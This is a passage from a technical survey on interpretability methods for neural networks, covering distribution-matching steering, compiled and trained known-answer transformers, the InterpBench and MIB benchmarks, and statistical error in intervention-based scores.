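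Mean-difference steering adds the same vector to every activation, which moves the average to the right place but keeps the shape of the original distribution. *DiMaS* (2026), a method for steering robot-control models, instead learns an optimal transport map, which turns one distribution into another while moving the activations as little as possible overall. In the four-state example, such a map would send the two B states exactly onto the two A states and never activate $u_3$.

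Matching the distribution does not determine which A state each B state should become. Mapping the first B state to the first A state and the second to the second requires the same total change to the activations as the opposite pairing. Either pairing may be good enough for steering, but an experiment that tests an algorithm needs the pairing that changes the class and preserves everything else.

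### Binary, graded and undefined values

Natural activations often form clusters, and an alignment based on interchange interventions assigns values only to the points that inputs produce. Suppose a neuron is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones. Here are three ways the later layers might choose between "is" and "are":

| Rule | $h = -1$ | $h = 0.5$ | $h = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "are" if $h > 0$ | is | are | are |
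| "are" if $h > 0.8$ | is | is | are |
| "are" with probability $(h+1)/2$ | is | are, 75% of the time | are |

Swaps between real sentences copy only −1 or 1, so a binary variable would score 100% under all three rules. The swaps cannot show what 0.5 means, if anything. A researcher can extend the alignment by treating every positive value as plural, but that is a new hypothesis, and it is false under the second rule. If mean ablation sets the neuron to 0, the binary algorithm makes no prediction.

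Treating a graded quantity as binary can also merge values that later layers distinguish, as happened in the network that computes a maximum. An experimenter who claims that a variable is binary should vary the activation within each cluster and check that the output stays the same. Supporting a claim that it is graded requires source inputs that produce intermediate values.

Muratore and Mathis give an example of the graded case. On the science questions that Gemma answered correctly, it gave its preferred option an average probability of only 0.78, so its state contains more than a choice among four options. They compared subspaces by measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the patched model's probabilities and the source's, where zero is a perfect match. The divergence was 0.020 when they trained on the model's full probabilities and 0.117 when they trained only on its top choice.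 IIA would miss much of this difference.

They also requested probabilities that no prompt in their data produced, such as an even split between two answers. They measured the error by total variation distance, which runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). The error was 0.10 with their trained edits, 0.18 when they swapped in the training prompt with the closest probabilities, and 0.44 without an intervention. The subspace can therefore carry intermediate values. But they had trained the edits on such requests, so the result does not establish that the network uses those values on its own.

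### Why use unnatural states at all?

A causal claim is about what would happen under conditions that may never arise. For example, setting $S_1$ to 9 in the adding model while $x$ and $y$ are still 1 and 2 creates a state that no input produces, and the definition of causal abstraction requires the network to respond correctly to the matching intervention. Banning all such states would rule out many of the tests that distinguish causal abstraction from merely reading information off the activations.

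Unnatural states are also the only way to separate variables that always change together. If two neurons are equal on every input, no natural state can show which one a later layer uses. Makelov and colleagues describe their illusory patches as decoupling subspaces that are normally coupled. In one sense, Wu and colleagues are right to treat the result as a discovery about the network, because the pathway exists in the weights even if no input activates it.

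What the discovery means depends on the question. Grant and colleagues give another example of two signals that cancel, in which the sign of

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

decides the answer, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal on every input. The base activations are (1, 1, 1, 1), so $y$ is 1. The source activations are (3, 3, −1, −1), so $y$ is −1. Copying only $h_2$ gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and a $y$ of −1, exactly the source's output. Copying $h_1$ and $h_2$ together gives (3, 3, 1, 1) and leaves $y$ at 1.

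The single swap correctly shows that the output depends on $h_2$ when everything else stays fixed. But $h_1$ always cancels $h_2$ on ordinary inputs, so it would be wrong to conclude that $h_2$ determines the answer there. The joint swap keeps the two neurons equal and correctly shows that it does not. Grant and colleagues, like Makelov and colleagues, expect exact cancellation to be rare, but approximate cancellation would cause a milder version of the same error.

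A pathway that has been seen to open only under intervention might also open on an untried input. Tanyel and Ayvaz do not settle whether this is true of the pathways they found. Finding such an input would show that the pathway can operate without intervention, but a failed search would not settle the question.

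## Benchmarks, known-answer networks and statistical error

The small networks in earlier sections were useful because we knew what they computed. Nobody knows this for a trained language model, so when two methods yield different circuits, researchers have no known answer to check them against. Researchers therefore build networks whose algorithm they know in advance, and they also score methods on ordinary models with a shared set of tests.

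### Compiling a program into a transformer

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) presented Tracr, a compiler that translates short programs in a language called RASP into transformer weights without training. It turns elementwise instructions, which compute a new value at each position from the values already there, into MLP layers. It turns select-aggregate instructions, which average values from selected positions, into attention heads.

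One program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". On the input "xacx" it returns 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. An MLP layer marks each token as "x" or not, and a head then averages the marks. The residual stream of the compiled network has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the answer.

The compiler gives every variable its own subspace, perpendicular to all the others, and nothing else in the network writes there. An experimenter therefore knows the correct alignment exactly. But the compiled network is very different from a trained model. Most of its weights and activations are zero, and it omits the step that rescales the residual stream before each layer. Sun and Toneva add that compiled transformers often have more layers than they need, and that each head attends only to the positions its program selects.

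### Why interaction disappears

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the single-component interaction (INT) in 129 compiled programs. In 99 of them, INT was below 0.00001, effectively zero, for every component and pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

The program that counts "x" shows why. With "xacx" as the clean input and "aacx" as the corrupted one, the answers at the last position are 0.5 and 0.25, respectively. Denoising the MLP layer that marks the tokens restores 0.5, and noising it gives 0.25, so INT is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0. The head that reads the marks uses nothing else that differs between the two inputs, so the effect of the marks can't depend on the rest of the network.

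Interaction reappears when an operation combines two variables that both change. Suppose a program returns 1 if the input has more "x" tokens than "y" tokens, and 0 otherwise. The clean input is "xxy", the corrupted input is "xyy", and we patch the component that counts "x". Denoising makes the counts two each, and noising makes them one each. Both are ties, so both patched runs return 0. The clean run returns 1 and the corrupted run returns 0, so INT is 1.

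In the 99 programs, noising and denoising always rank components the same way. Testing a method only on these programs therefore wouldn't show how it handles a head like L9H9 in the IOI circuit, which ranks first with one type of patching and twelfth with the other. A compiled network also computes each variable in one place, so it has no backup components unless the program itself contains them.

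As in the adding model, joint effects can be non-additive even when INT is zero. In the first program, the MLP layer and the head form a chain. Noising either one, or both together, lowers the answer by 0.25, so their cross-component interaction is −0.25. Compiled networks can therefore test whether a method handles chains, but are a poor test of whether it handles redundancy.

### Training a network to follow a circuit

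DAS leaves the network's weights alone and searches for directions that match an algorithm. Interchange intervention training, which *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* introduced, does the reverse. The researcher fixes the alignment in advance and trains the weights until the network follows it. For a high-level variable $V$ aligned with the components $\Pi_V$, the loss is

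$$\sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\Big(\text{IntInv}(\mathcal{H}, b, s, V),\ \text{IntInv}(\mathcal{L}, b, s, \Pi_V)\Big)$$

where $b$ is the base input and $s$ the source input.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, found that because this method never swaps components outside the alignment during training, those components can still affect the answer. Suppose the algorithm stores $V = 3x$ and returns $V + 2$. A network could return the same answer by summing an aligned component $h = 3x$ and two unaligned ones, $n_1 = x$ and $n_2 = 2 - x$. With base input 1 and source input 5, swapping $h$ gives 15 + 1 + 1 = 17, which matches the algorithm's result when $V$ is swapped. But swapping $n_1$ changes the answer from 5 to 9, although under the algorithm it should have no effect.

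Their strict version adds a second loss, which swaps an unaligned component $U$ and penalises any departure from the correct answer $y_b$:

$$\sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \text{IntInv}(\mathcal{L}, b, s, U)\big)$$

This would penalise the 9. But each loss uses runs that swap only one variable at a time, so two unaligned components that back each other up could still go unpenalised.

InterpBench contains 86 small transformers trained this way. The target was a compiled program for 85 of them and a simplified IOI circuit, with no backup or negative heads, for the other. The 16 networks in the main evaluation reached 100% on their validation data, both for swaps that should change the answer and for swaps that shouldn't. With the original training method, components outside the circuit often affected the output.

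In one less reassuring check, only components in the circuit mattered under mean ablation, but others also mattered under zero ablation. We would expect this if an unaligned component adds a constant that later layers rely on, since only zero ablation removes the constant.

These networks' weights resemble those of ordinary trained networks much more closely than compiled weights do. The interaction measurements covered only the compiled programs, so they don't show how much interaction the trained versions have.

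### Testing circuit discovery against a known answer

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods for finding circuits on the 16 main networks. They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one. A random ranking scores about 0.5.

Automated circuit discovery (ACDC) did better than subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep. The difference was statistically significant ($p \approx 0.0004$), and a randomly chosen ACDC score beat a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons using circuits found by hand had not shown a clear difference between the two methods. Ordinary edge attribution patching did poorly. A refined version, EAP-IG, which calculates gradients at several points between the two inputs, did not differ detectably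 from ACDC.

This last result doesn't establish that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC, although Gupta and colleagues read it that way. The test found no difference, but with only 16 networks it could have missed one. They also describe the collection as a worst case, since a method that fails on such simple networks should fail on large ones. Their explanation for some of the failures weakens that argument, because training to 100% left the networks with very small gradients, which puts gradient-based methods at a disadvantage they may not face elsewhere.

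### The circuit track of MIB

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built mostly from ordinary language models. It covers IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and a network trained to follow a known IOI circuit. Every input has fixed source inputs, so that all methods are tested on the same interventions.

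In the first of its two tracks, a method proposes circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The benchmark replaces everything outside each circuit with activations from the source input and calculates the faithfulness

$$f = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{empty}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{empty}}}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and the empty circuit is the model with everything replaced. If $f_k$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share $k$ of the connections, the two scores are

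$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f_k\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f_k|\, dk$$

CPR measures how well a circuit performs the task, while CMD measures how far its behavior is from the full model's. For example, leaving out the Negative Name Movers might raise $f$ to 1.3, which improves CPR but counts as an error of 0.3 in CMD.

A good CMD is weak evidence that a method can find a small circuit, because circuits with more than 20% of the connections determine about 80% of either score, and those with less than 1% determine about 1%. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they contained the whole model would get a CMD of 0.75, close to the 0.69 to 0.75 that random circuits get on IOI.

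These are some of the IOI results:

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
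| Mask learned over all connections | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with steps between inputs is the best method overall. Compared with ordinary edge attribution patching, it does equally well on GPT-2 small, much better on Qwen-2.5 and slightly worse on the harder science questions in Llama (0.22 against 0.18).

Exact patching computes the effects that attribution methods approximate, yet it did worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that measuring connections one at a time poorly predicts the effect of removing many together. The first explanation is probably incomplete, because too few examples would add noise, which should pull an AUROC towards 0.5 and not well below it. The second can't fully explain the result either, because the attribution methods also measure connections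 one at a time.

### Changing one attribute and preserving the others

The second track tests whether a method can find a single variable, such as the carry in two-digit addition. If the base input is 17 + 25 and the carry value comes from 30 + 47, where nothing carries, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is IIA, except on IOI, where it is the error in a predicted logit difference.

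This track also includes part of RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark by Huang and colleagues on facts about cities. A city's continent, country and language are separate variables, and each prompt asks for one of them. Suppose the base city is Paris, the source city is Tokyo and the experimenter swaps only the continent. The answer should change to "Asia" if the prompt asks for the continent and stay "French" if it asks for the language.

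Half of the prompts ask about the swapped attribute and half ask about a different one. Copying everything about Tokyo gets the first half right and the second half wrong, and a swap that changes nothing does the opposite. Both score about 50%, unless the cities share an attribute. To score much higher, a method must change one attribute without disturbing the others.

The scores below are IIAs averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

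| What the intervention swaps | Position of the answer, science questions, Gemma | Carried one, Llama | Continent, Gemma | Country, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 76% (88%) | 54% (65%) | 75% (85%) | 57% (67%) |
| Selected neurons | 63% (80%) | 47% (58%) | 66% (71%) | 53% (65%) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 54% (70%) | 38% (55%) | 64% (72%) | 49% (56%) |
| The whole vector | 43% (74%) | 35% (45%) | 48% (62%) | 49% (57%) |

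DAS scores 4 to 13 points higher than selected neurons on average, and autoencoder features score lower than neurons on all four variables. Every method performs at chance on the variable for the carried 1 in Gemma.

Neither track tests the kind of joint intervention needed to support a claim about a whole algorithm. The circuit track changes many components at once, but all from one source input. It also never damages the circuit, so it can't detect backup components missing from the circuit, which only a completeness test would find. The variable track swaps one variable at a time. RAVEL checks that the other attributes stay the same, but it doesn't test taking the continent from one city and the language from another.

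### What a ranking can establish

A ranking on MIB can show that one method produces more of the predicted outputs than another on the benchmark's tasks, models and source inputs. This helps people choose a method for a similar job. It also makes some general claims hard to defend, such as the claim that autoencoder features are better units than neurons for isolating a known variable.

The benchmark can't establish that the winning method found the right mechanism. DAS trains on almost the same quantity that the benchmark measures, so part of its lead may reflect better optimisation, much as Tanyel and Ayvaz found for DAS's scores on CausalGym. Methods for finding circuits also do better when they search with the same kind of ablation that the evaluation uses. On IOI in GPT-2 small, edge attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when it searched with source-input activations and 0.29 when it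 searched with average activations.

Low scores are also ambiguous, because the language models may have no variable for the carried 1 or may store it in a form that none of the methods can isolate. A known-answer network would resolve this ambiguity, but Gupta and colleagues aligned their variables with whole components. Testing DAS requires networks with variables in known subspaces, and they leave training such networks to future work.

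### The population behind a score

Each of these scores is also an estimate from a sample. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* writes the true value as

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D},\ I \sim \Pi}\big[Y(X, I)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs, $\Pi$ the distribution of interventions and $Y$ a result between 0 and 1. For IIA, $Y$ is always 0 or 1.

The choice of $\Pi$ can matter more than sampling error. In one experiment, the high-level model was a pruned version of a network that recognises handwritten digits, keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. Each intervention replaced the values of a random set of these neurons with their values on another image. When each neuron had a 10% chance of being in the set, about 26 changed together and the two networks agreed 99% of the time. When the chance was 50%, about 128 changed and agreement fell to 69%.

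Once the population is fixed, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval for the true value. With $n$ independent tests and a permitted error probability $\delta$,

$$|\hat\theta - \theta| \leq \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Suppose an experimenter measures an IIA of 90% on 1,000 independently drawn pairs and wants a 95% confidence interval. Then $\delta$ is 0.05, $\ln 40$ is 3.69, and the margin is $\sqrt{3.69/2000} = 0.043$. The interval runs from 85.7% to 94.3%. Because each result is either 0 or 1, an exact binomial calculation is also possible, and it gives a narrower interval of about 88% to 92%.

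A margin of one point requires about 18,400 pairs under Hoeffding's formula. MIB's simple multiple-choice task has 260 examples, and 260 independent results would give a margin of about eight points, so small gaps between methods on this task may be due to chance. Pairs that reuse the same few sentences are not independent and carry less information than the same number of independent pairs.

### Looking at the results before the test is over

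The interval above is valid only if the experimenter chooses $n$ in advance. An experimenter who checks after every hundred pairs and stops when the result looks good has many chances to be misled. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value, however often the experimenter checks.

The simplest construction gives the $n$th interval the error probability $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$, and these probabilities sum to $\delta$ over all $n$. In the example with 1,000 pairs, being able to stop at any time more than doubles the margin, from 4.3 to 9.5 points.

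A better construction tests each candidate value by betting against it, and rules the value out if the gambler's money reaches 20 times the starting amount. If the value is true and the bets are fair, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%. For example, a gambler betting against an IIA of 90% could multiply the money by $1 + \frac{1}{2}(Y - 0.9)$ after each test, where $Y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Each success then multiplies the money by 1.05, so 62 successes in a row are enough to rule out 90% and all lower values. In the paper, an unpruned network that never disagreed with itself needed 64 tests to certify 90% by this method, compared with 889 by the simpler one. In 500 simulated evaluations with a check after every ten tests, the betting intervals contained the true value 96.6% of the time at a nominal 95%.

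### Hunting for failures without changing the question

An experimenter who finds a failure will want to test more cases like it, but the average then describes a harder population than the original one. The paper corrects for this by drawing interventions from a mixture,

$$q = (1 - \alpha)\,\Pi + \alpha\,\tilde q$$

where $\tilde q$ concentrates on suspected failures, and multiplying each result by $\Pi(I)/q(I)$. The weight can't exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. The experimenter may revise $\tilde q$ after every test, provided that the choice comes before the next result.

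Suppose 10% of interventions are of a kind that always fails and the rest never fail, so the true failure rate is 10%. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\tilde q$ devoted entirely to the failing kind, that kind makes up 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 37% of the tests, so the unweighted failure rate would be 37%. Weighting each failure by 0.1/0.37, or about 0.27, brings the estimate back to 10%.

The guarantee holds under adaptive testing, but the experiments show little practical gain. The two versions of adaptive sampling needed medians of 1,708 and 3,800 tests to certify that a pruned network's fidelity was at least 90%, while ordinary random sampling needed 1,217. Even for showing that fidelity was below 70%, random sampling needed the fewest tests, with a median of 88 against 118 and 201 for the adaptive versions. These comparisons used only five runs each.

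A certificate also has the weaknesses of the score it is based on. The paper certified that circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small recover at least 95% of the logit difference on IOI. Its score caps recovery at 100%, so it would hide the inflated effects that learned directions can produce. The three-head circuit consists of the Name Movers, whose clean outputs already contain the results of earlier steps, so a precise estimate of 96% doesn't mean that these three heads perform the task alone.

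### Reporting the best of many

Reporting the best score from a search causes a different error. Suppose all 144 heads of GPT-2 small have a true IIA of 50%, and a researcher tests each one on its own 100 pairs. The best head will typically score about 63% by chance alone. An ordinary 95% confidence interval around that score runs from about 53% to 72%, which excludes the true value.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* recommends dividing $\delta$ by the number of candidates, among other options, although its experiments don't test this correction. Here the correction would widen the interval to about 45% to 78%, which includes 50% again. The best-layer scores in MIB are also maxima. A maximum over many layers and token positions tends to be too high when the same data are used to choose the location and to score it.

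Dividing $\delta$ by the number of candidates doesn't work for a learned subspace, because DAS chooses among infinitely many directions. Instead, the researcher can finish the search, fix the subspace and measure it once on pairs that weren't used to choose it, which makes the ordinary confidence interval valid.
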